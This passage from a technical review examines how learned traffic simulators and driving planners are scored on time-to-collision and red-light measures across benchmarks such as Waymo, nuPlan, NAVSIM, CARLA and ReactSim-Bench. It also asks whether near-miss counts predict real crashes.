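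The 366 remaining events are less alarming if most of them are queue stops. In the example, the car is doing only 11 km/h when its TTC reaches 1 s. The group doesn't report events by speed, though SUMO's log gives the reporting vehicle's speed at its lowest TTC. That speed, together with the encounter type, would separate slow overshoots from cases where the driver noticed the queue too late.

Most of the 199 red-light violations were probably also overshoots, in which the vehicle stopped just past the line and waited there. A vehicle that drives straight through a red saves its whole wait. Without the rear-bumper input, Enactor's average trip was 0.95 s shorter than SUMO's, which adds up to 975 s over all 1,026 vehicles, or about 5 s per violation. With a signal cycle of about 90 s, that is too little if most violators skipped the wait. However, delays elsewhere could have offset some of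 the saving, since 37 vehicles failed to move off properly on green.

On this reading, violations fell from 199 to 5 mainly because of a correction to where vehicles stop. That matters because a car over the line may block a crossing, but it is different from teaching a network to respect signals.

Raw IntTrajSim's trips were 11.9 s shorter than SUMO's on average. By the same arithmetic, that is 70 s saved for each of its 175 violations. Hardly any driver waits that long on a 90 s cycle, so its vehicles must also have gained time in other ways, for example by leaving the queue too quickly.

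It isn't clear why information about the car ahead should help so much at the stop line, since the first car in a queue has nobody in front of it and Enactor already received the line's position. The group says this information gives the network a geometric reference for stopping. That may be right, but they report only one trained network for each version, which is too few to show how much of the improvement comes from the added information.

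### What the KL divergences compare

The divergences in these studies don't compare the full distributions of speed and travel time. The group first fits a normal curve to each distribution, then computes the divergence between the curves. With μ for the mean, σ for the standard deviation, and subscripts m for the model and s for SUMO, the formula is

KL = ln(σ_s/σ_m) + (σ_m² + (μ_m − μ_s)²) / (2σ_s²) − ½.

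Travel times for the final Enactor have a mean of 28.78 s and a standard deviation of 16.53 s, compared with 28.19 s and 16.26 s in SUMO. The formula gives a divergence of 0.0009, which matches the published value. It also reproduces the other published values for the first site, except the speed divergence for raw IntTrajSim. The published value of 0.132 results from swapping the two distributions. With the distributions in the same order as for the other values, it would be 0.140.

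The formula uses only the mean and standard deviation, so any two distributions that share them have a divergence of zero. This is a serious weakness for speeds at a signal, where many vehicles are stationary and the rest are moving. SUMO's speeds have a mean of 2.82 m/s and a standard deviation of 3.77 m/s, and a normal curve fitted to them implies that about 23% of speeds are negative. Traffic that stood still 64% of the time and otherwise moved at a constant 7.9 m/s would have a divergence of almost zero from SUMO's.

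The low divergences therefore show that average speed and travel time, and their spread, were close to SUMO's. Comparing the shapes of the distributions would require histograms or another method that doesn't assume a normal curve.

### The second site

The second site is the same junction without the middle lanes on the eastbound and westbound approaches. The group trained networks for it from scratch. The results therefore show only that the training method worked at both sites, though *Enactor* presents them as evidence that the model generalises across layouts. A test of generalisation would run a network trained on one site at the other.

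| Driver | Mean travel time | Travel-time KL | Speed KL | Red-light violations | TTC events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO | 32.3 s | – | – | 0 | 42 |
| IntTrajSim | 22.4 s | 0.119 | 0.039 | 278 | 794 |
| Enactor with rear-bumper input | 33.4 s | 0.002 | 0.013 | 1 | 534 |

Enactor again nearly eliminated violations but had far too many TTC events. If all three runs had the same number of vehicles, Enactor's rate of TTC events per vehicle-second was 12 times SUMO's, and IntTrajSim's was 27 times SUMO's. Correcting for exposure increases Enactor's advantage over IntTrajSim here, from 33% fewer events to 55% fewer per vehicle-second.

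Displacement error would have been a poor predictor of the difference in red-light violations, of which IntTrajSim had 278 and Enactor had one. Over two-second predictions at this site, IntTrajSim had a slightly lower average error than Enactor (0.122 m against 0.128 m) but a higher final error (0.309 m against 0.269 m).

Enactor also had a new fault at this site, with 82 slow passages through the middle of the junction compared with 41 in SUMO. The group's inspection suggests that vehicles accelerated too slowly when the light turned green. Another 20 vehicles stopped well short of the line on green, compared with 3 in SUMO.

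### How far the results reach

The group reports one run per model at each site, which is enough to establish the gap between Enactor and SUMO but not every smaller difference. At the first site, Enactor's rate of 12.4 events per 1,000 vehicle-seconds looks better than IntTrajSim's 15.4. The difference is 2.9 standard deviations if events are independent, but only 1.3 if they come in clusters of five.

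Using SUMO as the reference limits what the TTC counts can show. SUMO's 32 events reflect its own rules for following and yielding, and nobody has compared that number with the real junction. If real drivers there come within a second of colliding more often than SUMO's do, a model that matched SUMO would be too cautious. The gap between the learned models and SUMO could also be larger than the counts suggest, because SUMO's device misses any sideways conflicts the models cause.

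The group trained Enactor on real traffic using an hour of fish-eye video from a junction beside the campus, with the first 54 minutes for training and the last six for testing. The test measured only displacement error and was open loop, because a recording can't show how traffic would have moved if a vehicle had behaved differently. The version trained on unsmoothed tracks was off by an average of 0.83 m after 2 s and 2.04 m after 10 s, compared with 0.96 m and 3.61 m for the best constant-velocity prediction.

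These errors look small partly because vehicles were stationary in a large share of the frames. An error of 2 m is also about as large as the gap between two cars in a queue. The test therefore doesn't show whether Enactor's vehicles would stop safely behind real ones or obey the signal.

Not every learned simulator does so much worse than SUMO. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) converted scenes recorded by Waymo's cars into SUMO road networks and ran SUMO and two learned models, SMART and TrafficBots, for 60 s each. The collision rate was 0.35% for SMART, 0.47% for SUMO and 25% for TrafficBots. However, SMART's vehicles left the road more often than SUMO's, at 2.1% against 0.7%.

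SMART's low collision rate shows that a learned model can simulate a minute of traffic with no more collisions than SUMO. It doesn't show that SMART keeps realistic distances, because Liang didn't count near misses over the 60 s. In one of SMART's scenes, traffic waited properly for nearly 50 s while other vehicles crossed. Then both directions set off together, and the left-turning vehicles drove into the path of oncoming ones, causing several collisions within four seconds.

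## How driving benchmarks score these two measures

Developers of learned driving models usually report results on public benchmarks, which combine several measures into one score. The benchmarks differ in what they count as a TTC failure and how heavily they penalize it, and some don't check for red-light violations.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

A model entered in the Waymo challenge receives one second of recorded traffic and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, the score uses these versions to estimate how likely the model is to produce the eight seconds that were actually recorded. In 2025 Waymo limited the TTC measure to vehicles and added a measure of whether each vehicle ran a red light.

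Montali and colleagues compute time-to-collision (TTC) only for a vehicle that is following another, which they determine from the two vehicles' headings and the sideways distance between them. Two cars about to collide at a right angle therefore have no TTC.

For each road user, the evaluator calculates the likelihood of a measure such as TTC in four steps:

1. Pool the values from all 32 futures and all 80 time steps, which gives 2,560 values.
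2. Sort them into bins and find the share in each bin, after adding 0.1 to every bin's count so that no share is zero.
3. For each recorded time step, look up the share of the bin that the recorded value falls in.
4. Average the logarithms of these shares and take the exponential.

With p_t for the share at recorded step t and T for the number of steps, the formula is

likelihood = exp((1/T) Σ ln p_t).

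In this invented example, model A matches the recorded car exactly, and model B never comes within 2 s of hitting the car ahead:

| TTC | Recorded car | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 s | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 to 5 s | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Above 5 s, or none | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Likelihood | – | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Model B drives more safely but gets half the score, because it assigns almost no probability to something the recorded driver did. The example also shows that a perfect match doesn't score 1. Montali and colleagues submitted 32 copies of the recorded driving itself, which scored 0.722 overall, and they treat this as the practical upper limit.

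The TTC part of the score barely separates good models from very bad ones. Montali and colleagues tested an agent that puts every road user within a few tens of centimetres of the same point. Its collision score was zero, but its TTC score was 0.734, compared with 0.832 for the best entry of 2023 and 0.881 for recorded driving. This is probably because most vehicles have no other road user close ahead most of the time, so almost any model puts most of its TTC values in the right bin.

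The weights reduce the effect of TTC and red lights further. Waymo's *Scenario Generation* page describes a sister competition that uses the same families of measures but also has models choose where road users start. *SHRED*, by Fauth, Nguyen and colleagues, lists that competition's weights as 25% each for collisions and leaving the road, 10% for TTC and 5% for red lights. The paper also tests simulated traffic that follows the recorded paths under a simple car-following rule. Ignoring traffic lights lowered this traffic's score by only 0.01, from 0.663 to 0.653.

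### Cornelisse's tests of the Waymo score

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested the nine measures that the challenge used before it added traffic lights. The first test used only scenes whose recordings contained no collisions or vehicles off the road. On these scenes, recorded driving scored 0.82 and a random policy scored 0.45.

Cornelisse then added artificial collisions to the recorded driving. Adding a collision at every time step of one of the 32 futures barely changed the score, but adding a single collision to each of the 32 cut it from 0.82 to 0.57. The evaluator records only whether a road user collided at any point in a future, so a brief touch counts the same as a collision lasting eight seconds. If one future in 32 contains a collision, the collision likelihood falls from about 1 to 0.97. Because that likelihood has a weight of 25%,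 the score drops by about 0.008.

The second test used 5,000 ordinary training scenes. Cornelisse took the recorded driving and set every collision and off-road indicator to zero, to represent a driver who behaves exactly like the recorded humans but never collides or leaves the road. This driver scored 0.72, which would rank 35th of 36 on the 2025 leaderboard. That ranking is only a rough guide, because the leaderboard uses different scenes and includes a traffic-light measure. Cornelisse places the same score in the middle or lower part of the 2024 leaderboard, which has no traffic-light measure. The 0.72 is unrelated to the 0.722 that Montali and colleagues report for recorded driving with its faults left in.

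Waymo arguably never meant the score to measure safety. As Cornelisse acknowledges in a footnote, Waymo presents the challenge as matching the distribution of real driving, which includes mistakes.

That reply is insufficient because many of the recorded mistakes are probably not real. In Cornelisse's sample, 4.2% of recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. The dataset records ordinary driving, so nearly all of those collisions must be labelling errors, such as two boxes that overlap because a sensor misjudged a car's size. Reproducing these errors doesn't make a simulator more realistic. The red-light measure probably has the same problem, because many signal labels in the Waymo data are wrong.

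### nuPlan

nuPlan tests planners in closed loop, in scenes that last 15 seconds. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe its score as a product of pass-or-fail checks and a weighted average. The checks cover at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving against traffic and making too little progress. The average gives TTC and progress a weight of 5 each, speed-limit compliance 4 and comfort 2. Nothing in the score checks traffic lights.

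To compute TTC, the evaluator projects all road users forward at constant velocity in steps of 0.1 s. It ignores some collisions, such as those with a vehicle behind. The planner passes if its lowest TTC in the scene stays above 0.95 s, so one brief drop below that threshold in a 15-second scene gets the same failing score as tailgating throughout.

Even at this low threshold, an ordinary stop can fail. A car that brakes steadily to a stop 2 m behind a stationary vehicle fails if it brakes harder than 4.4 m/s², but if it stops 1 m behind, the limit is only 2.2 m/s². Recorded human drivers passed in 94% of 1,118 test scenes. Some of the failures were probably close stops like these, so a planner that scores below 100% isn't necessarily worse than a human.

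### NAVSIM

NAVSIM's four-second plans start from scenes in the same recordings, and the other road users move as they did when recorded. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the first version of its score, with each part between 0 and 1, as

score = collision × road area × (5 × progress + 5 × TTC + 2 × comfort) / 12.

The planner passes the time-to-collision (TTC) check if its TTC stays above 0.9 s. The evaluator projects the planner's car forward in 0.3 s steps and repeats the check every 0.1 s of the plan, so the coarse steps should miss few collisions.

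NAVSIM's developers multiply the component scores within each scene and then average over scenes. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), which uses 12,146 NAVSIM test scenes, warns that averaging each component over scenes first and then multiplying gives a different total. Suppose a planner has one collision and one TTC failure in ten scenes and is otherwise perfect. It scores 90 out of 100 if both happen in the same scene and 86 if they happen in different scenes, even though each component's average is the same in both cases.

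Dauner and colleagues tried to include traffic lights in the first version but dropped them because the signal labels often wrongly showed the human driver running a red light. The second version, the extended score, includes traffic-light compliance as a multiplier, so running one red light reduces the scene's score to zero. It also adds a check on driving direction and replaces the old comfort measure with measures of lane keeping, smoothness and consistency between successive plans, each with a weight of 2. The weights now add up to 16, so a TTC failure lowers the score by 31 points instead of 42.

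According to *CodeWAM* (2026), the evaluator detects a red-light violation by checking whether the planned path enters a region that it has stored as closed by a red light. Autoware, an open-source program for driving cars, documents its own adaptation in *EPDMS Metrics*. This version records a violation when any part of the car overlaps the stop line while the signal requires it to stop. A car that enters on yellow and still has its rear wheels on the line when the light turns red would fail, even though its front crossed legally. At 10 m/s, a 5 m car overlaps the line for half a second.

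According to Autoware's documentation, the score's TTC check projects the planner's car at constant velocity but takes other road users' positions from the recording. If the car ahead brakes during the next 0.9 s, the check includes that braking, which an ordinary TTC calculation would miss. When the planner's car is outside a junction and inside a single lane, the check counts only objects within 30° of straight ahead. In a junction, it also counts objects to the side.

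### The human-fault filter

The extended score excuses any fault that the human driver also committed in the same scene. With m for the planner's result on a check and m_human for the human's, the filtered result is

m̃ = 1 if m_human = 0, and m otherwise.

The filter lets benchmarks score traffic-light compliance even when the labels are unreliable. Without it, if the data wrongly showed red while the human drove through on green, every planner that also drove through would score zero. The filter also helps when breaking a rule is reasonable, such as when a driver must briefly use the oncoming lane to pass a parked lorry. Autoware exempts the consistency check from the filter because that check compares the planner with itself.

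The filter can't distinguish a wrong label from a real fault, so it excuses real violations too. It also ignores how the fault happened. If the human driver overlaps a misplaced box in the data, that counts as failing the collision check, so a planner that hits a pedestrian in the same scene would lose no points for it.

The filter should rarely excuse collisions or TTC failures in NAVSIM's standard test scenes. Dauner and colleagues removed scenes in which the human scored below 80 on the first version of the score, and a TTC failure alone limits that score to 58. But the first version didn't check traffic lights, so scenes in which the human ran a red light, or was wrongly flagged for running one, stayed in. Most of the violations the filter excuses are therefore probably red-light violations, and an evaluator can't tell from the final score how many it excused.

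The filter also leaves some label errors uncorrected. If a light is wrongly labeled red and the human driver was still approaching it when the recording ended, a planner that drives slightly faster and reaches the line scores zero. If a red light is labeled green, a planner can run it without penalty. It would help to publish the number of violations before filtering and the number of scenes in which the filter removed a violation.

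Published scores may not be comparable, because the developers corrected an error in the filter after researchers had begun to use it. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks results from the earlier version with an asterisk. A score reported without the version could come from either one.

### CARLA

The CARLA leaderboard tests planners on complete routes in the CARLA driving simulator. It penalises collisions and red-light violations but has no TTC measure. A planner's score for each route is the percentage of the route it completed multiplied by a penalty factor.

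Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each red light run multiplied the score by 0.70, and each collision with a pedestrian multiplied it by 0.50. Running two red lights therefore cost about as much as hitting someone. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaced the repeated multiplication with

penalty factor = 1 / (1 + Σ c_j n_j),

where n_j is the number of violations of type j and c_j is the cost of each, 0.40 for a red light and 1.0 for a pedestrian.

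| Red lights run | Factor in version 2.0 | Factor in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Under the old rule, a planner could score higher by stopping early than by finishing the route. Suppose a planner runs one red light per kilometre on a 10 km route. It would score 30 × 0.7³, or about 10 points, if it stopped after 3 km, but less than 3 if it finished. CARLA reports that participants were looking for the best moment to stop, and changed the formula for that reason. Under the new formula, the same planner scores 14 points by stopping after 3 km and 20 by finishing.

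The new formula doesn't completely remove the incentive to stop early. A planner that has driven 9 km of a 10 km route without a fault and is about to run a red light scores 90 if it stops for good and 71 if it runs the light and finishes. Stopping gives the higher score whenever the next violation would lower the score by more than finishing the route would raise it.

A planner that behaves the same way still scores lower on longer routes. At one violation per kilometre, the factor in version 2.1 is 0.56 on a 2 km route and 0.20 on a 10 km route. Neither version divides the violation count by the number of red lights the planner faced, so scores from different sets of routes aren't comparable.

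### ReactSim-Bench

In the Waymo challenge, an entrant's software controls both the automated car and the traffic around it. Montali and colleagues suggest a better test would use a car the entrant doesn't control. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from nuPlan recordings. It replaces the automated car's recorded path with a different one and tests whether simulated traffic reacts to it.

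Suitable paths came from running a planner 16 times in each scene, discarding paths that were impossible or caused no conflict, and checking the rest by hand. This produced 2,636 eight-second scenes. In 937, the car keeps to its recorded route but changes speed; in 900, it shifts sideways; and in 799, it goes in another direction. If the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion, at least one collides with the car in 83% of scenes, and time-to-collision falls below 0.5 s in 98%.

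The benchmark counts the vehicles whose TTC to the automated car falls below 0.5 s at any moment. At that TTC, a vehicle closing at 10 m/s would need to brake at 10 m/s² to avoid contact, which is more than most cars can manage. The calculation requires the automated car to be ahead of the other vehicle, roughly in line with it and pointing in a similar direction, so it isn't designed for crossing conflicts. The benchmark has no red-light measure.

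The table gives averages per scene. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model also controlled the automated car.

| Traffic model | At-fault collisions with the car | Vehicles with TTC below 0.5 s | The same, when the model also drives the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording | 0.98 | 1.54 | – |
| CTG | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| VBD | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| MTR | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
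| SMART | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| CATK | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| TrajTok | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

All six learned models react to some extent, since they do much better than a replay. But with the three best models, six to eight times as many vehicles come dangerously close as when the model also drives the automated car. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model in control of every vehicle can coordinate them to avoid conflicts. The scenes are also harder because the researchers chose the new paths to cause trouble, and the table doesn't show how much each effect contributes. They don't report how human drivers would have coped, so a realistic count is unknown.

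Resemblance to the recording did not reliably predict these results. When each model drove all the vehicles, MTR's positions differed from the recording by an average of 2.5 m and CTG's by 1.9 m. But with an independent car, MTR had a quarter as many collisions as CTG. CATK is a version of SMART with additional closed-loop training, which made its speeds and accelerations more realistic but did not improve its reactions. Zhang and colleagues describe CATK as slightly worse at reacting, but the difference in low-TTC counts is about 14 vehicles out of more than 1,000 and could easily be chance.

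The collision and TTC counts can also rank models differently. MTR had fewer collisions than VBD but more vehicles with a TTC below 0.5 s, so its vehicles more often had little time left to avoid a collision.

The same kind of model scores better with different settings on the two benchmarks. Montali and colleagues found that a model scored 0.575 when it made a new prediction twice a second and 0.338 at ten times a second, since each new prediction adds error. In ReactSim-Bench, predicting more often than once a second generally helped, because the model had more up-to-date information about what the automated car was doing.

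### Training on the score

When developers train or select models by a benchmark's score, its weights influence how those models trade one failure against another. The table shows how many points out of 100 an otherwise perfect planner loses for one failure, and how many it loses for staying still throughout a scene in which it could have moved.

| Score | One TTC failure | One red light run | Not moving |
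|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 31 | not checked | 100 |
| NAVSIM, first version | 42 | not checked | 42 |
| NAVSIM, extended | 31 | 100 | 31 |
| CARLA 2.0 | not checked | 30 | 100 |
| CARLA 2.1 | not checked | 29 | 100 |

nuPlan sets the score to zero if the planner covers less than 20% of the distance that the human covered. NAVSIM has no such rule, so a stationary car that stays put can score 69 on the extended version. A planner trained to maximise that score should wait whenever it thinks going carries more than a 31% risk of a collision or a red-light violation. That could make it freeze at difficult junctions.

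The same arithmetic favors reckless driving when the risk is lower. Suppose the planner can't detect whether the light is red. Waiting scores 69 points, while going scores 100 on green and zero on red. If the chance of red is 25%, going scores 75 on average, so it has the higher expected score. Few people would want a car to enter a junction on those odds. The score favors it because a violation only loses the points for one scene, a penalty far smaller than the harm a crash would do.

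NAVSIM and nuPlan give TTC and progress equal weight, so covering 10% less distance raises a planner's expected score only if it lowers the chance of a TTC failure by more than ten percentage points. If it lowers the chance by only five points, the planner scores higher on average by driving the full distance, despite the additional near misses.

PDM-Closed, the main component of the planner that won nuPlan's 2023 competition, generates 15 candidate paths, simulates each for four seconds, scores them with a fast copy of most of the benchmark's measures, and follows the best. Dauner and colleagues report results for a closely related version of the planner on 1,118 scenes. It passed the TTC check in 93% of them, compared with 94% for the human drivers, so choosing paths by the score didn't make it safer than people by this measure. It scored 90–92 on progress, compared with 99 for the human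 drivers. They often exceeded the speed limit and the planner didn't, so its lower progress isn't clear evidence that it was too cautious.

NAVSIM's score developed from the one inside PDM-Closed and still measures progress against the best safe path that PDM-Closed can find. Planners that drive like PDM-Closed may therefore have an advantage.

Later planners learn to predict the score. NVIDIA (2025) describes a competition entry, judged by the extended score, that generates many possible trajectories and filters them with a network trained on safety, comfort and traffic-rule measures. The planner in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* also learns to predict the parts of the score. This has an advantage over copying a single human drive because the planner can learn that more than one choice is acceptable. But a high score then partly reflects how well the network predicts the evaluator,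 including the evaluator's mistakes.

In the data for Waymo's sister competition, Fauth and colleagues noticed that scenes with more pedestrians had more labelled collisions. So in scenes with more than four pedestrians, they made every second pedestrian collide with something. This raised their score from 0.616 to 0.624, and their entry came third. They conclude that the labelled collisions are probably all noise, and that the score encourages entrants to imitate that noise.

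Some entrants in the main Waymo challenge removed collisions from their simulations. One generated complete futures and replaced those in which vehicles collided. Montali and colleagues object that this can remove collisions the automated car caused, which would make a dangerous planner look safe in the simulator.

An evaluator can look for this kind of fitting by scoring the model on a measure its developers didn't use in training. For a planner trained on NAVSIM, a good first check is the distribution of the lowest TTC in each encounter. The training score is the same at 0.91 s as at 5 s, so training doesn't reward a larger margin unless progress or comfort requires one. If the planner's lowest TTCs cluster just above 0.9 s and those of human drivers don't, the planner has learned the threshold. Counting encounters with TTCs below 1.5 s would then show many more close approaches than the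 benchmark does.

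## Whether these counts predict crashes

A count of near misses can predict crashes in three senses. Junctions with more near misses may also have more crashes, which would help a city decide where to spend money. A low TTC may mean that a particular encounter is about to end in a crash, which matters to a warning system. Or a change that reduces near misses may also reduce crashes, which matters to someone comparing two driving models. Evidence for one sense doesn't establish the others. Traffic volume, for example, ranks junctions by crashes quite well but doesn't show whether a particular encounter is about to end in a crash.

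### Ranking junctions by crash risk

In 2008 the Federal Highway Administration tested whether SSAM, its conflict-counting program, could rank intersections. Researchers modelled 83 four-way signalised intersections in British Columbia in the microsimulator VISSIM and ran an hour of morning peak traffic five times at each. They used SSAM to count conflicts with a TTC of up to 1.5 s and a PET of up to 5 s, then compared the counts with at least three years of insurance claims for crashes between vehicles. The average intersection had 56 simulated conflicts an hour and 38 real crashes a year.

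| Predictor | Rank correlation, all crashes | Rear-end crashes | Lane-change crashes | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated conflicts | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Daily traffic volume | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The correlations for conflicts are statistically significant, but simply counting the cars predicted crashes better in every comparison.

The 41% comes from the fitted curve

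crashes per year = 0.119 × (conflicts per hour)^1.419.

Crash counts vary between junctions by more than chance alone would produce. This R² is the share of that extra variation that the curve accounts for, not the usual squared correlation. An ordinary regression on the logarithms of both counts gave an R² of 0.27.

Volume reached an R² of 0.68 on these 83 junctions, which is a fairer comparison for the 0.41 than the earlier models the researchers point to. Those volume-based models of urban signalised junctions had R² values between 0.25 and 0.41, which makes 0.41 look respectable, but they covered other junctions.

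The simulation was limited because it covered only the morning peak. Daily traffic was 20 times peak-hour traffic at some junctions and 51 times at others. Scaling the conflict counts by this ratio improved their correlation with crashes, though the report doesn't give the size of the improvement.

A harder test is whether conflict counts help predict crashes once traffic volume is known. If they do, junctions with more conflicts than expected for their traffic should also have more crashes than expected. The researchers found 20 junctions with excess crashes and 12 with excess conflicts, but only one junction was on both lists. Two unrelated lists of those lengths would share about three. When they ranked junctions by the size of each excess, the correlation between the rankings was 0.00 by one method and 0.03 by another.

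They warn that this test may be unfair, because crashes and conflicts grow differently with traffic. In their fitted models, doubling the traffic on both roads multiplies crashes by 3.3 but conflicts by only 1.7, which could distort both lists. Still, the result does not support the idea that simulated conflicts reveal dangerous junctions that a traffic count would miss.

I'd expect this result from the way the simulations worked. Every junction had the same default car-following and lane-changing rules and range of desired speeds, and only the layout, signals and traffic differed. A junction where people speed, or where a hedge hides the cross traffic, would look no worse in the simulation than any other. The study therefore tests conflicts generated by VISSIM, and TTC measured from real trajectories at the same junctions could have predicted crashes better.

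### Too few crossing conflicts

The simulated conflicts were also of the wrong kind. The last column below shows the hourly counts scaled to a year, using the average ratio of daily to peak-hour traffic of 25.

| Type | Share of simulated conflicts | Share of real crashes | Conflicts per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 94.2% | 67.5% | about 19,000 |
| Lane-change | 5.6% | 12.5% | about 6,000 |
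| Crossing | 0.2% | 19.9% | about 100 |

Gettman and Shelby give an overall ratio of about 20,000 conflicts per crash, which varied by type. The same scaling gives about 13,000 for all types together. Both figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, too rough to convert conflicts into crashes.

The simulations produced too few crossing conflicts partly because the researchers had added rules about who must yield, to stop vehicles from driving through each other. At one junction, going from 8 rules to 32 cut simulated crashes from 28 to 6, but it also cut crossing conflicts from 22 to 4. Rear-end conflicts stayed at 73. The PET limit removed more crossing conflicts. If a driver began a left turn, braked hard and then waited for the road to clear, PET exceeded 5 s and SSAM dropped the encounter. The Federal Highway Administration later concluded that PET shouldn't have been used as a filter.

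Gettman and Shelby report that vehicles drove through each other in all four simulators tested. In VISSIM, some following vehicles drove through a car that had stopped halfway through a lane change. SSAM was good at finding such faults, and the developers of VISSIM and TEXAS revised their software as a result. But the researchers discarded these crashes as artefacts and kept the near misses, which came from the same driving rules.

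Several later studies compared simulated conflicts with conflicts filmed on the street rather than with crashes. Essa found misplaced conflicts, and Huang and colleagues found large errors for crossing conflicts. These results suggest that the weaknesses seen in 2008 were more than early problems with a new method. But neither study tests whether today's simulators are any better at ranking junctions by crashes.

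### Warning of a crash in a particular encounter

Tests on individual encounters use recordings, which avoids the problem of simulated drivers. Jiao and colleagues scored several measures on crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, the American study of instrumented cars. A measure had to flag the conflicting vehicle for at least half a second during the dangerous period and give no alarm for other vehicles during safe periods earlier in the same recordings.

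The table shows what share of each measure's alarms were false when its threshold was loose enough to catch a given share of the dangerous events.

| Measure | False alarms, missing at most 20% of dangers | False alarms, missing at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Learned spacing measure | 11% | 19% |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 14% | 33% |
| Anticipated collision time | 15% | 21% |
| Time advantage | 26% | 36% |
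| Emergency index | 29% | 46% |

TTC does nearly as well as the learned measure unless the evaluator wants to catch almost every danger. It does worse mostly with vehicles that aren't in the same lane. In rear-end events, TTC could catch as many as 90% of dangers with only 9% of its alarms false. With vehicles in the next lane, 37% of its alarms were false even when it caught only 80% of dangers. In the 93 crossing and turning events, no threshold caught 80%.

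Anticipated collision time detected 80% of those crossing and turning events, and 21% of its alarms were false. A measure based on time to contact can therefore work for such events, and the problem may again be the equal-headings assumption in this TTC formula.

These error rates are probably too low. The recordings don't show which vehicle was the dangerous one, so Jiao and colleagues chose it by a vote among the measures and dropped events where the vote had no clear result. That left 2,591 of 4,875 events. Events that most of the measures missed were likely to be dropped. The test kept 39% of crashes and 54% of near-crashes.

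The share of false alarms also depends on how common dangerous encounters are. Suppose a measure flags 90% of dangerous encounters and 1% of safe ones. If half of all encounters are dangerous, 99% of its alarms are correct. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, which is closer to ordinary driving, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

A more basic limit is that a measure can score well by detecting that a driver needed to act. Only 110 of the 2,591 events were crashes, and SHRP2 defines a near-crash as a situation that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre. TTC is much weaker at predicting whether the driver will act in time. Mohamed and Saunier, for example, found very low TTCs in many conflicts that ended safely.

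*Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which a useful measure must give an alarm no later than the moment a crash becomes unavoidable. To find that moment, the paper works backwards from each crash. At each time step, a program takes the other vehicles' recorded movements as given and searches for any braking and steering, within the limits of a real car, that would avoid contact. The crash counts as unavoidable from the first time step at which the search finds nothing.

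Yan and colleagues tested three measures on 5,000 simulated motorway trips without a crash and 50 with one. TTC had the worst overall trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms, and MPrISM had the best. MPrISM assumes that the other vehicle will do the most dangerous thing it can. It missed the fewest dangers but often gave an alarm when one car was merely overtaking another. Yan and colleagues plot these error rates as curves and give no table.

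TTC did poorly because the version tested considers only the vehicle ahead in the same lane, while about half of the simulated crashes were angle crashes or sideswipes. When another car cut in, TTC gave no alarm before the crash became unavoidable, because the other car was still in its own lane. TTC also missed a real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where a driver entered without giving way. MPrISM gave an alarm 0.7 s before that crash became unavoidable. This is strong evidence against using lane-based TTC at junctions, but we can infer little from it about two-dimensional TTC.

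The two tests also define false alarms differently. Yan and colleagues count any alarm on a trip without a crash as false, even if the driver escaped only by braking hard. An evaluator counting near misses would want to keep the hard-braking cases. *HERMES* lists alarms given after evasive action has begun among TTC's false alarms. In *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues add that they assumed perfect sensing and used simple scenarios with one other vehicle, so a car on the road would do worse.

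### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value methods estimate how often crashes happen from near misses alone. The analyst takes all encounters whose lowest TTC is below a threshold u and records how far below it each one fell, y = u − TTC. If the threshold is far enough into the tail, these shortfalls approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution,

P(shortfall > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

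Here σ sets the typical size of a shortfall and ξ sets how quickly large ones become rare. At contact TTC is zero, so the shortfall equals u. The probability that an encounter below the threshold ends in a crash is therefore

P(crash) = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ),

and multiplying by the number of such encounters per year gives the expected number of crashes. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−u/σ). If ξ is at or below −σ/u, the tail ends before it reaches contact and the estimate is zero. A related version keeps only the lowest TTC in each block of time, such as an hour, and fits the generalised extreme value distribution to those.

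The answer is extremely sensitive to ξ. Suppose a junction has 10,000 encounters a year below 1.5 s, and σ is 0.2 s:

| ξ | Expected crashes per year |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 5.5 |
| +0.1 | 37 |

With 100 recorded near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which is too large to tell these rows apart. With all 10,000, it is about 0.01. If ξ is really zero, the 95% range is then roughly 3 to 9 crashes a year, and error in σ would widen it. The method can work, but it needs more data than an afternoon of video provides.

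It also rests on several assumptions:

- **Crashes continue the pattern of near misses.** The curve fitted between 0.3 and 1.5 s must still hold at zero.
- **The encounters are independent, and conditions are stable.** Events in queues come in clusters, and a busy morning has a different tail from a quiet night.
- **The encounters are of one kind.** If most low values come from cars stopping in a queue, the fitted tail describes queues and not crossing conflicts.
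- **TTC is accurate near zero.** A curve fitted to the suspicious near-zero values in St-Aubin's recordings would predict far too many crashes.

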